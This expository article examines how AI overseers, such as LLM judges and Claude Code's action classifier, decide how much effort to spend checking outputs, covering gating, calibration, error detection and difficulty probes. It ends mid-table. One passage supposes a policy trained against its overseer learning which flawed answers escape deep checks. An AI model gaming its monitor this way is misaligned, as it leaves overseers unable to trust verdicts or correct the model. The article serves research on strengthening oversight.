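# Do AI Overseers Know When to Think Harder About What They Are Checking?

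## What an AI overseer is and how it decides how hard to look

An AI overseer is a model or a person whose verdict on an AI system's output determines whether that output is rewarded, let through or blocked. Human raters did much of this work for the first chatbots, but language models now do a growing share of it because human reading is slow and expensive. A language model in this role is called a judge, and the model whose answers or actions it checks is called the policy. A judge may score a single answer, pick the better of two, or mark an answer right or wrong. Accepting a flawed answer or a dangerous action is called a miss, and rejecting a sound one is called a false alarm.

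In training, the overseer's verdict on each answer becomes a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers with high rewards more likely. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) contains about the simplest version. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads a factual question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, then outputs a letter. The reward is 1 if the letter means "correct" and 0 otherwise. Many tasks have no reference answer, so developers write a list of criteria instead. In the common scheme that *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, the judge outputs True or False for a criterion, and True adds that criterion's weight to the reward. Both rewards depend only on the judge's output, so a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a correct one. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity* warns that weaker judges may accept long, wrong answers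 and thereby mislead training.

When an AI agent is in use, an overseer approves or blocks its actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, runs commands on a user's computer, and it used to ask the user's permission first. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that since August 2026, the default on most paid plans has been an automated classifier that blocks irreversible or destructive actions and those aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the user. If the classifier misses a harmful command, the command runs, whereas a miss in training pushes the policy slightly in a bad direction.

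### Why some items get more effort than others

Effort means the resources an overseer uses on one check. For a judge, it is mostly reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model writes as working before it gives its verdict. It can also be a second opinion from a stronger model or an hour of a person's time. In the simplest arrangement, every item gets a quick check and only some also get a deep one.

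The obvious reason not to check everything deeply is that deep checks take more computation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much more in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. They used open models from the Qwen3 family, which can answer with or without written reasoning. Each model judged pairs of answers both ways, so any difference came from the reasoning. Reasoning used between 3.4 and 11.2 times as many tokens, depending on the dataset. It clearly improved accuracy on mathematics and code, where a judge has to verify intermediate steps. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little, and in places accuracy fell. In individual cases, Zhang and colleagues found that judges had reasoned their way into irrelevant considerations. A deep check is therefore usually better than a quick one, but for some items it makes no difference, and for a few it makes the judgment worse.

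Effort can also vary by degrees. A judge asked twice about the same answer may give two different scores. Given a fixed number of queries for many answers, *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) allocates more of them to the answers whose scores vary most. Models that solve problems can vary their effort too. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model whose first token commits it to no reasoning, short reasoning or long reasoning. On mathematics problems, the two briefer modes were more accurate than the long one because the model had used them for the easy problems.

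A gate is the rule that turns an estimate into a decision to stop or look harder, and escalation is passing an item on to the deep check. Some gates act before any judging. Zhang and colleagues trained one that picks the mode using only a numerical summary of the question and the two answers. Other gates use the result of the quick check. In auto mode, a one-token filter comes first and only what it flags gets written reasoning, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

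To test fairly whether their trained gate chose the right items to reason about, Zhang and colleagues compared it with a baseline that switched reasoning on at random, equally often. The baseline's accuracy rose roughly linearly with compute, and the gate was more accurate for the same compute. On data similar to its training data, the gate matched, and often beat, a judge that reasoned about every item, while using about half the tokens. It also beat the random baseline on benchmarks outside its training data, so at least in this setting, the choice of items itself improved accuracy.

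### Monitoring and control

A gate joins an estimate to a decision. Psychologists have long studied the same pairing in people under the name metacognition, which means judging one's own thinking and using that judgment to decide what to do next. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) sets out a framework that is still in use. It splits thinking into an object level, which does the work (such as remembering a word or reading a proof for mistakes), and a meta-level, which keeps a model of how the work is going. Monitoring carries information from the object level up to that model. Control goes from the meta-level down to the object level, and starts, continues or ends the work. Nelson and Narens compare control to speaking into a telephone handset and monitoring to listening. Speaking brings in no information, so control needs monitoring to have anything to go on.

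One experiment in their chapter shows how the pair can fail. College students studied items at their own pace, with instructions to stay on each until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. They later recalled 49% of the items. The problem was that they became sure too early, not that they stopped when they were sure.

*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) extends the framework from memory to reasoning. It compares monitoring to a thermostat, which tracks the temperature and signals the furnace to start or stop. The most important signal here is the "feeling of rightness", or how correct a first answer feels. In the experiments the paper reviews, people give a fast answer to a problem, rate how right it feels, and then reconsider for as long as they like. People with a strong feeling of rightness spend less time reconsidering and change their answer less often than people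 with a weak one. The feeling depends on cues, such as how quickly the answer came to mind, that may be poor guides to accuracy.

Ball and Richardson (2025) retell the standard example in *Metareasoning*, their review of the field. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents and stop there, but the correct answer is 5 cents. Ackerman and Thompson point out that most people can find the correct answer, so they fail largely because they decide not to reconsider.

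That decision also changes over time. People working on a hard problem start by holding out for an answer they trust but gradually settle for less, sometimes submitting answers they think have a 20% chance of being right. A long check can therefore end because the standard has dropped, even though the doubt remains.

In an AI overseer, the monitoring is the judge's difficulty judgment (its estimate of how hard an item is to check correctly) or its confidence in a verdict, and the control is the gate. The comparison does not require a language model to feel anything, since a probability can replace the feeling. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses "metacognition" in this sense, describing a model's awareness of its own uncertainty as the layer that governs when an agent should search and what it should trust. Researchers have worked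 far more on monitoring than on control. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026), an overview, lists many methods for spotting a model's errors but finds very little work on using such signals to control how much effort a system makes.

### Calibration and error detection

How good is the monitoring? There are two common measures, and they can disagree completely about the same judge.

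Calibration is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches the share of its verdicts that are correct. A judge that gives ten verdicts with 80% confidence in each is calibrated on those ten if eight are right, and overconfident if only five are.

Error detection depends only on the order of the confidences, not their size. It is usually scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains as a bet. One right and one wrong prediction are drawn at random, and the bet is that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins. For example, a judge might give three right verdicts with confidences of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong ones with 70% and 50%. Of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong verdict, the bet loses only the one that pairs 60% with 70%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or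 about 0.83. Guessing would score about 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors because it is the same for every answer.

The opposite case, poor calibration with perfect ranking, matters more for a gate. Suppose a judge gives ten verdicts, six right and four wrong, with 99% confidence in each right one and 95% in each wrong one. Its calibration is terrible, because it is right 60% of the time but its average confidence is above 97%. Yet its AUROC is 1, because every wrong verdict ranks below every right one. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note more generally in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged,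 because the order stays the same.

Real models show milder forms of this. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, had models answer questions and then say, yes or no, whether each answer was correct. They used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the model's confidence. On a set of trivia questions, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 54% right. Its confidence was off by about 25 percentage points on average, but its AUROC was 0.83. On school mathematics problems, the same model was much better calibrated, off by about 7 points, but slightly worse at ranking its errors, with an AUROC of 0.77. These models were checking their own answers, which is somewhat different from judging another model's. People can show a similar pattern. Ackerman and Thompson cite a study in which training students on difficult logic problems reduced their overconfidence but did not change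 their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration for deployment, because it doesn't measure how often verdicts with a stated confidence of 90% are correct. Yona and colleagues recommend putting discrimination, their word for this kind of ranking, ahead of calibration. For a gate, the more important measure depends on the escalation rule. Ranking is enough for a gate that escalates the 200 verdicts with the lowest confidence, but one that escalates everything below 80% needs calibrated confidence. With the judge from the last example, which ranks verdicts perfectly but never reports confidence below 95%, the second gate would escalate nothing. Calibration also helps estimate how many errors remain among the verdicts that nobody rechecked.

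### A thousand answers and two hundred deep checks

For example, an overseer might receive 1,000 answers, of which 100 are flawed. The quick check catches 60% of the flawed answers it handles, and the deep check catches 90%. The budget covers 200 deep checks, so the other 800 answers get only the quick check.

Without deep checks, the overseer would catch 60 flawed answers. Deep-checking a flawed answer raises the chance of catching it from 60% to 90%, which adds 0.3 catches on average. Deep checks on sound answers add no catches. The expected total is therefore 60 plus 0.3 times the number of flawed answers among the 200 that the gate selects for deep checks.

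| How the 200 are chosen | Flawed answers among the 200 | Caught by deep checks | Caught by quick checks | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 18 | 48 | 66 |
| By a good gate | 80 | 72 | 12 | 84 |
| By a bad gate | 5 | 4.5 | 57 | 61.5 |

A random draw of a fifth of the answers picks up a fifth of the flawed ones, which is where the 20 comes from. The good gate cuts the misses from 34 to 16 without using more tokens, even though 120 of its 200 picks are sound answers that needed no second look. A gate can therefore flag many sound answers and still be useful. Shakarian mentions a working system of this kind in which slightly under half of the error flags were correct and overall accuracy still reached 88%.

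The bad gate is the worrying one because it uses the entire budget but catches only 1.5 more flawed answers than no deep checks would, and fewer than deep checks assigned at random would. This can happen only if flawed answers look easier to check than sound ones, so that the deep checks go mostly to sound answers. That could happen, particularly if the policy trains against the overseer and learns which answers escape a deep check. The arithmetic leaves out false alarms and assumes that the 60% and 90% rates hold for whichever flawed answers land in each group, which won't be true of real flaws.

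The remaining questions are where real overseers fall between 61.5 and 84, what moves them towards one end or the other, and whether the people who run them can find out. An overseer whose total is below 66 would do better to choose at random which items to examine closely than to rely on its own sense of difficulty.

Human overseers also have to decide how hard to look. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, lists "systematic human error" as a research problem in its *Cognitive Science* agenda, because human judgments serve as training signals and are distorted by limited attention and biases. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, adds the habit of ending a search at the first option that seems good enough. One of the institute's open questions is whether raters can learn how much time each choice deserves. According to work the agenda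 cites on how best to divide that time, raters should decide quickly when a choice is very easy or very hard, because extra thought is wasted in both cases.

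## Three meanings of "hard to check"

In the example of the thousand answers, a deep check raised the chance of catching a flaw from 60% to 90% for every flawed answer. With real answers the gain varies, and people who call an answer "hard to check" may mean any of three things. Solving difficulty is how hard the problem is to solve from scratch. Error risk is the chance that the overseer's quick verdict on a particular answer is wrong. The benefit of a deep check is how far that chance falls when the overseer thinks for longer.

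If the quick check errs on an item with probability q and the deep check errs with probability d, the error risk is q and the benefit of the deep check is q − d, which can be zero or negative.

A gate should choose items by the benefit of a deep check, q − d. The expected number of wrong verdicts equals the sum of q over all items, minus the sum of q − d over the items that get a deep check. The gate can't change the first sum, so with a fixed number of deep checks, it minimizes wrong verdicts by giving them to the items where q − d is largest. If some deep checks use more tokens than others, it should rank items by benefit per token instead. Solving difficulty and error risk are useful to a gate only to the extent that they predict the benefit, and often they don't.

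### Four items and two deep checks

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) includes a problem that asks how likely an even sum is when two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes. The sum is even if both pick 2, the only even prime (probability 1/36), or if both pick odd primes (25/36), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18. GPT-4o gave a tidy solution that overlooked the case of two 2s and answered 25/36. The judge, an open model called Qwen2.5-72B, described the reasoning as sound and accepted it. The same judge rejected a smaller model's answer of 1, which came from a solution that contradicted itself, and worked out 13/18 while checking it. The judge caught only one of the two errors, although the problem was equally hard to solve in both cases.

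Other problems, such as Sudoku and the logic puzzle 3SAT, are hard to solve but easy to check. In 3SAT, the task is to find true or false values for many variables that satisfy every condition in a long list of short conditions. Finding the values can take enormous effort, but anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into each condition. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) note in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that the computing time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with its size, while the time needed to check a solution grows only polynomially.

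For some questions, thinking longer doesn't help. Suppose an answer gives the year a village built its church, and the judge never learned the year and cannot search for it. Lu and colleagues note that checking a factual answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing one. Without that knowledge, the judge may do no better than chance, even after ten thousand tokens of thinking.

Finally, a judge can reject a correct answer because the judge cannot solve the problem itself. In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The bags end up with the same contents with probability 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob can pick are the colour Alice moved. GPT-4o, as the judge, calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct answer.

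The table lists invented error rates for these four items, which are based on the assumption that the deep check is no better than the quick one at solving the bag problem.

| Item | Hard to solve? | Quick check wrong | Deep check wrong | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes answer that misses a case | No | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| Proposed solution to a large 3SAT puzzle | Yes | 20% | 0% | 20 points |
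| Year of the village church | No (a lookup) | 50% | 50% | None |
| Correct answer to the bag problem | Yes | 60% | 60% | None |

With quick checks alone, the judge would make 2.0 errors on average. If the gate assigns two deep checks to the problems that are hardest to solve, the average falls only to 1.8. Assigning them to the two verdicts most likely to be wrong lowers it to 1.5, and assigning them where a deep check would help most lowers it to 1.3. The gap between 1.5 and 1.3 matters for gates that rely on the judge's confidence, because confidence is at best an estimate of error risk.

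### Problem difficulty and misses

Zhou and colleagues tested how well the difficulty of solving a problem predicts a judge's errors. They took 4,444 problems with known answers from 12 benchmarks: 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 exercises in reasoning about text. Fourteen open models, with between 2 billion and 72 billion parameters, and GPT-4o each attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the share of correct answers, averaged over all 15 models. The same models then acted as judges. They saw up to eight answers per problem from each model, half of them wrong where possible, and had to explain their thinking and call each answer correct or incorrect without a reference answer.

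The judges recognised correct answers more often on easier problems, in all three subject areas and across model families. How often they caught wrong answers was not consistently related to difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to judges' tendency to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. On a hard problem, the judge's own answer is often wrong, so it mistakes a correct answer for a wrong one, as in the bag problem. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms on hard problems, its own solution contained an error. Such errors matter less when the answer under review is also wrong, because two wrong answers usually differ and the judge still rejects the one under review. Solving difficulty therefore mostly predicts false alarms.

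The strength of the model that wrote the answer did predict misses. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Both figures come from the same problems, which every model had got wrong at least once, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. Wrong answers from weak models more often contained a contradiction or an arithmetic slip, or stopped without a final answer. Strong models tended to make one mistake early and then reason consistently from it, as GPT-4o did with the primes.

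Lu and colleagues ran 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how similar the written solutions were for each pair in a subset of 12 models. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. So the risk of a judging error also depends on which model wrote the answer and which model is judging it, and a description of the problem doesn't include that information.

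This makes problem difficulty a poor guide to where misses lie, though not a worthless one, because the policy gets more of the hard problems wrong. If a judge accepts 40% of flawed answers at every level of difficulty, and the policy gets 10% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones wrong, misses will make up 4% of the answers to easy problems and 24% of the answers to hard ones. A gate that escalates hard problems would then find more misses than one that escalates at random. But it could not identify which answers to the same problem are misses, and during training a policy often answers the same problem many times. It also would not respond as the policy improved and its mistakes became harder to see, because the problems would stay the same.

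Escalating flawed answers to hard problems may also achieve little if the deep check consists of asking a more capable judge. Zhou and colleagues scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they reject, so guessing scores 0.5. On mathematics problems with pass rates of 10% to 30%, the score levelled off at around 0.65 as the judges' own problem-solving ability increased, while on problems of medium difficulty it rose steadily. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter judge with GPT-4o likewise made little difference on very easy or very hard problems, or when the answers came from strong models.

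Two judges in the same study were an exception. Both were Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before their verdicts, and they did catch more errors on easier problems, though strong models' mistakes were still harder for them to catch than weak models'. Since a deep check usually consists of long reasoning, the flat relation between difficulty and misses probably describes quick checks better than deep ones. All these models are also well behind today's best, though Zhou and colleagues found the same two trends in mathematics with a 235-billion-parameter judge. The trends also held when they replaced the true pass rate with an estimate that needs no answer key, based on how much eight attempts by a small model disagreed.

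### Is checking easier than solving?

A common hope for AI oversight is that checking is easier than solving, so that a judge can supervise a policy at least as capable as itself. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on proofs, where there is often no final answer to compare. It used 200 solutions to 80 recent problems from ten mathematical competitions, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the leading models of 2025. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps, and they counted a step as wrong if it built on an earlier mistake.

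Each of the three models then graded its own solutions. Pandit and colleagues compared the share of steps a model got right (its solve rate) with the share it graded the same way the experts did (its verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems, which makes Pandit and colleagues somewhat optimistic about judges that are weaker than the models they check.

A verification rate above the solve rate is less encouraging than it looks. A judge that marked every step correct would agree with the experts on exactly those steps that were correct, so its verification rate would equal its solve rate. A judge that beats the solve rate has therefore only done better than one that approves everything. Some of the 29 judges that Pandit and colleagues tested barely managed that, and the weaker ones approved nearly every step. GPT-5 had a balanced accuracy of about 87% on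 single steps, while Llama-3.3-70B had 54%, close to chance.

Contrary to *Variation in Verification*, Lu and colleagues found that tasks that were easier to solve also tended to be easier to check. Across their nine benchmarks, models judged answers more accurately on the tasks they solved more accurately. Part of the disagreement may come from measuring overall accuracy. On an easy task most answers are right, and judges accept most right answers, so a judge can be accurate overall while catching few flaws. Lu and colleagues also compared whole tasks, whereas a gate usually has to choose between answers within one task. Their results are still useful for comparing tasks, because they show that judging improved final answers more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where the judge needs to know the answer already.

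### When more thought improves the verdict

Researchers can directly measure the benefit of a deep check by having the same judge assess an item with and without one. Zhang and colleagues did this by comparing judges with and without reasoning, and three of their cases show the possible outcomes.

The first was a question about how many times 7 divides the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. Without reasoning, the judge preferred the more detailed of two solutions, even though that solution miscounted the contribution of 49, which contains two factors of 7. With reasoning, the judge did the count itself, got 8 and chose the correct solution. In a question about why Mars looks red, one answer credited iron oxide and the other copper oxide. The judge chose iron oxide with or without reasoning, so the extra tokens did not change the verdict. On a medical question, the judge chose the right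 answer without reasoning, but with reasoning it focused on a detail about the frequency of a tuning fork and switched to the wrong one.

These outcomes explain why reasoning helped so much more in mathematics and code than on safety and knowledge questions. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) are more positive about reasoning overall in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They tested the three smallest Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a standard test in which judges choose between two answers. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. That multiple is lower than most of the multiples Zhang and colleagues report, partly because it measures all computation, including reading the question and answers, rather than tokens alone.

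The gain from reasoning was uneven here too. It was 19 points on reasoning tasks and almost as large on difficult chat comparisons, but only 1 point on ordinary chat, where the quick verdict was already right 95% of the time. On safety, reasoning raised accuracy from 84% to 88%, but a written list of criteria without reasoning raised it to 95%, because the judge had lacked a standard to apply. The benefit of a deep check also depends on the judge, which can be too weak to gain from reasoning. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% on the difficult chat comparisons with or without it.

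It also depends on how the judge spends the effort. Pandit and colleagues ran the open model gpt-oss-120B at low and high reasoning settings. Its score for grading proof steps, which penalises a judge that accepts or rejects too freely, rose from 61 to 75 out of 100. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 short checks by gpt-oss-20B barely improved its score. They suggest this is because each step of a proof depends on the ones before it, so several rushed readings can't replace one careful reading.

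### A gate that estimates the benefit

Zhang and colleagues built their gate, which they call RACER, to estimate the benefit and weigh it against the cost. Its training data record, for every item, whether the judge was right in each mode and how many tokens it used. The goal is the highest accuracy that a budget allows:

maximise E[r(z, a)] subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

Here z is a question with its two candidate answers, and a is 1 if the gate turns reasoning on and 0 if it doesn't. The reward r is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The number of tokens relative to a judgment without reasoning is c, the average over items is E, and the budget is C.

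Training handles the limit by putting a price on computation, written λ. The price goes up while average spending exceeds the budget and comes down when there is money left over. Leaving out some refinements, the gate favours reasoning when

expected gain in accuracy > λ × extra cost

For example, if λ is 0.02 and reasoning would add 4 units of cost, the expected gain has to exceed 8 percentage points. This rule doesn't include solving difficulty or error risk. If the quick check's verdict has a 50% chance of being wrong and reasoning would leave that chance at 50%, the overseer keeps the quick verdict.

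Such a gate can fail when the items it is used on differ from its training items. The full version of RACER guards against this by maximising accuracy under the worst mix of items within a set distance of the training mix, while keeping cost within budget under the worst mix for cost. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. In practice, the accuracy calculation in training gives extra weight to items the judge got wrong, and the cost calculation gives extra weight to high-cost items.

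Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts of the guard separately. They trained one gate on data where reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as not reasoning, then moved it to data where it cost 4.7 times as much. The version with a guard on cost stayed within its budget but was less accurate than the others. When the shift was from expensive items to cheaper ones, the version with a guard on accuracy gave the best results. They switched the cost guard off in the larger trial on public benchmarks. With an average budget of four times the cost of the cheapest judgment, RACER beat the best of three earlier routing methods by a modest 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points.

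The guard is limited because reweighting can make familiar items more or less common but cannot introduce a kind of flaw that none of the training items had. This matters for overseers used in training, because a policy that learns to make new kinds of mistakes would take the gate outside the range the guard covers.

A method that takes less compute is to ask the judge whether it needs to reason. Zhang and colleagues put this yes-or-no question to three sizes of Qwen3 model. All three answered yes more than 99% of the time, so accuracy and compute use were practically the same as when the models reasoned about everything.

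### The smallest sufficient budget

RACER chooses between two levels of effort, but effort can vary continuously, which suggests another way to define difficulty. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) define a problem's difficulty for a given model as the least reasoning the model needs to answer correctly. To measure this, they have the model write out its full reasoning, then divide the text into steps. They cut the reasoning off after each step, starting with no reasoning, and add a sentence that forces the model to answer immediately. The difficulty is the number of steps before the first correct answer, and it is undefined if no cut gives a correct answer.

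Under this definition, escalation is worthwhile for a judge when the smallest sufficient budget is larger than the quick check's but no larger than the deep check's, because the deep check can then correct the verdict. If the quick check's budget is already sufficient, the deep check is unnecessary. If the deep check's budget is also too small, or no budget is sufficient, as with the village church, the deep check is wasted effort.

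Caldarella and colleagues studied models that solve problems, and their measurement would need to change for a judge. A judge forced to answer "correct" or "incorrect" will be right about half the time by luck, so its first right verdict means very little. A better test would measure when the verdict becomes right and stays right over repeated runs.

The length of a model's reasoning was a poor measure of this kind of difficulty. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, a Qwen3 model wrote 373 steps on average. Stopping at the first correct answer would have cut the average to 30. It would also have raised accuracy from 58% to 92%, because on a third of the problems the model reached the correct answer and then abandoned it. Caldarella and colleagues call this harmful overthinking, unlike verbose overthinking, which wastes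 tokens but leaves the answer right.

In one of their examples, about a food web, the model first answered correctly that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared. It kept reasoning and changed its answer to herring, although by its own explanation herring would increase. They classified roughly 4,800 harmful cases, all from models that work with images. Most of the errors came from faulty logic or from misreading the picture, and few came from arithmetic.

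A model could not achieve the 92% in practice, because finding the right place to stop requires the answer key. The figure may also overstate how good the early answers are, since a model forced to answer hundreds of times will sometimes be right by accident. Caldarella and colleagues partly address this objection by pointing out that lucky guesses should be most common on multiple-choice questions, yet harmful overthinking was about twice as common when the model had to write its own answer.

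Caldarella and colleagues tried ending the reasoning without using the key, once the answer had stayed the same for five steps in a row. This halved the length of the reasoning, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, and the share of problems on which the model reached the correct answer and then lost it rose from 10% to 18%.

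## Whether models can tell how hard a problem is

A gate that acts before checking starts needs an estimate of difficulty, and the obvious source is the model itself. Most research on such estimates has studied models solving problems rather than checking answers. Researchers use three main methods: they ask the model how hard a problem is, read an estimate from its activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes the text), or let it answer and measure how much its answers vary or how long they are.

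Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, compared these methods on the same questions, using two open models that read images as well as text. They counted a question as easy for a model if the model answered it correctly on all three tries, and as hard otherwise. The table gives their results on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen hard question as harder than a randomly chosen easy one.

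| Method | AUROC, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AUROC, InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Ask a different model | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Measure agreement among the model's answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Read the model's activations | 0.93 | 0.92 |

When asked directly how hard each question was, Qwen2.5-VL rated almost all of them easy and identified only 1% of the hard ones. Measuring agreement between a model's repeated answers worked for Qwen but barely for InternVL. This method classed 80% of InternVL's hard questions as easy, presumably because InternVL often repeated the same wrong answer.

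The most accurate method uses a small neural network to predict from the model's activations whether the final answer will be right. It does this after the model has read the question but before the model starts writing. This method has an unfair advantage in the comparison, because the network learned from the model's past answers, marked right or wrong, and a model given only the question has no such record.

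### Asking about difficulty, effort and ability

Other studies got better results from asking models, and the wording of the question made a difference. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026), Bao, Cui and colleagues had models rate competition mathematics problems from 1 to 5 by how hard a strong AI model would find them. They compared the ratings with the share of other models that got each problem wrong. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.47 on one set of problems, HARP, and 0.39 on another from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) for school students. When models instead gave the probability that they would answer correctly, the correlations were 0.39 and 0.29.

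Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested twelve models on 38 tasks, from programming to moral judgment. After answering, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with the effort the task took, its ability to do the task and several other qualities, including how pleasant the task was. For most models, high effort or low ability predicted a wrong answer better than low confidence did. Using each model's best rating instead of confidence raised AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average, though this gain is somewhat overstated because the best rating was chosen after the results were known. Effort was most useful on tasks that need reasoning, and ability and confidence on tasks that need recall. Larger models reported less effort on the same tasks, so the ratings depend on the model as well as the task.

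The models gave those ratings after answering, but a gate may need a rating beforehand. In a second experiment, Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models decline to answer difficult questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% right when it had to answer everything. With the option to decline, it was right on 32% of the questions it answered, and on 39% when the prompt told it to consider the required effort first. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the same instruction raised accuracy only from 52.4% to 53.0%, because the model rarely declined the questions it would get wrong. Yet Gemini's advance ratings did help to predict which questions it would get wrong, so in Nelson and Narens's terms, its monitoring was better than its control.

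### Reading difficulty from activations

A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each of a model's activations by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights on problems of known difficulty and test the formula on other problems. If it predicts their difficulty well, the activations contain information about difficulty in a simple form, though the model may not use that information.

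Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, fitted such probes to 60 open models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. They used 500 AMC mathematics problems, 500 grade-school word problems from GSM8K, and problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. The difficulty labels came from human results for AMC and Codeforces, and from language models' success rates for GSM8K.

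Lugoloobi and Russell's best probes reached a rank correlation of 0.88 on AMC problems, 0.81 on Codeforces and 0.58 on GSM8K. These scores are slightly inflated, because they tried many layers and token positions in each model and reported the best. They conclude that models encode what humans find hard better than what other models find hard. That may be right, but the human labels came from AMC and Codeforces, while the model labels came from GSM8K. GSM8K problems are all fairly easy, so there is less variation in difficulty for a probe to detect.

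*The LLM Already Knows* also complicates that conclusion, because it predicted a model's failures very well from activations. Its labels recorded whether the model itself succeeded, whereas the GSM8K labels recorded whether other models did. A gate has to estimate how hard a problem is for one particular judge, so the result for a model's own failures is more relevant.

Model size made little difference to the AMC result. Probes on the smallest models, with half a billion parameters, still reached 0.82 to 0.84, although models of that size presumably fail most competition problems. The probes may therefore rely largely on features that hard problems share, such as topic or wording, which a model can represent without being able to solve the problems.

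### When the model keeps changing

Lugoloobi and Russell also followed the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math through reinforcement learning on 8,890 mathematics problems. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 65% to a peak of 76%. They fitted new probes after every training step. Probes for human difficulty stayed about as accurate or improved, while probes for model-derived difficulty lost up to half their accuracy in the early and middle layers. This was a single run of one small model, so the pattern may not generalize.

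This would matter for a judge because developers retrain judges and replace them with newer models. Labels based on which problems models used to fail may no longer match the current judge's abilities. In this run, even newly fitted probes became worse at predicting such labels. Human difficulty is a more stable target, but because it stays the same when a judge learns to handle a certain kind of problem, a gate based on it would keep sending those problems to the deep check. Developers can avoid this by testing the judge on items with known answers after each update and refitting the gate to the judge's current mistakes.

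A model may not put in more effort when a probe detects greater difficulty. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) found components of Qwen2.5-7B that responded differently to hard and easy mathematics problems. When they strengthened the "hard" components and weakened the "easy" ones, the probe's average difficulty estimate for problems that human annotators had rated 3 rose from 2.7 to 3.8, but the model's answers became 14% shorter. Lee and colleagues interpret the shorter answers as the model giving up early.

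Their later tests, which added control conditions, gave mixed results. Qwen's answers became shorter when the adjustment was meant to make problems seem easier, but changing randomly chosen components shifted the probe's estimate more than changing the selected ones. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 267 more tokens on average when the adjustment was meant to make problems seem harder. A similar adjustment made Lugoloobi and Russell's small Qwen model write longer answers, but accuracy mostly fell, and in their example the extra text was a single repeated word. So a model that can detect difficulty won't necessarily put in more effort, and any extra effort may not help.

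### Varying answers and long solutions

A developer without access to a model's activations can give it the same problem in different words and see whether its answer changes. Bao and colleagues used seven versions of each problem, including a Chinese translation and a dialogue. They compared all 21 pairs of answers and defined inconsistency as the share that did not match. On one problem about complex numbers, Qwen3-8B first chose the correct option, E. Over the seven versions, it chose E twice and A three times, and it gave no usable answer twice. Four pairs matched (one of Es and three of As), so the inconsistency was 17/21, or 0.81. Three quarters of the reference models got this problem wrong, so the inconsistency was a better guide to its difficulty than the correct first answer.

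The next table shows how closely four such signals tracked the share of other models that failed a problem. Ranges cover the results for the two problem sets, and the last two columns combine both sets.

| Signal | All problems | Problems the model got right | Problems it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency across rewordings | 0.53–0.56 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Variety among repeated answers to the same wording | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
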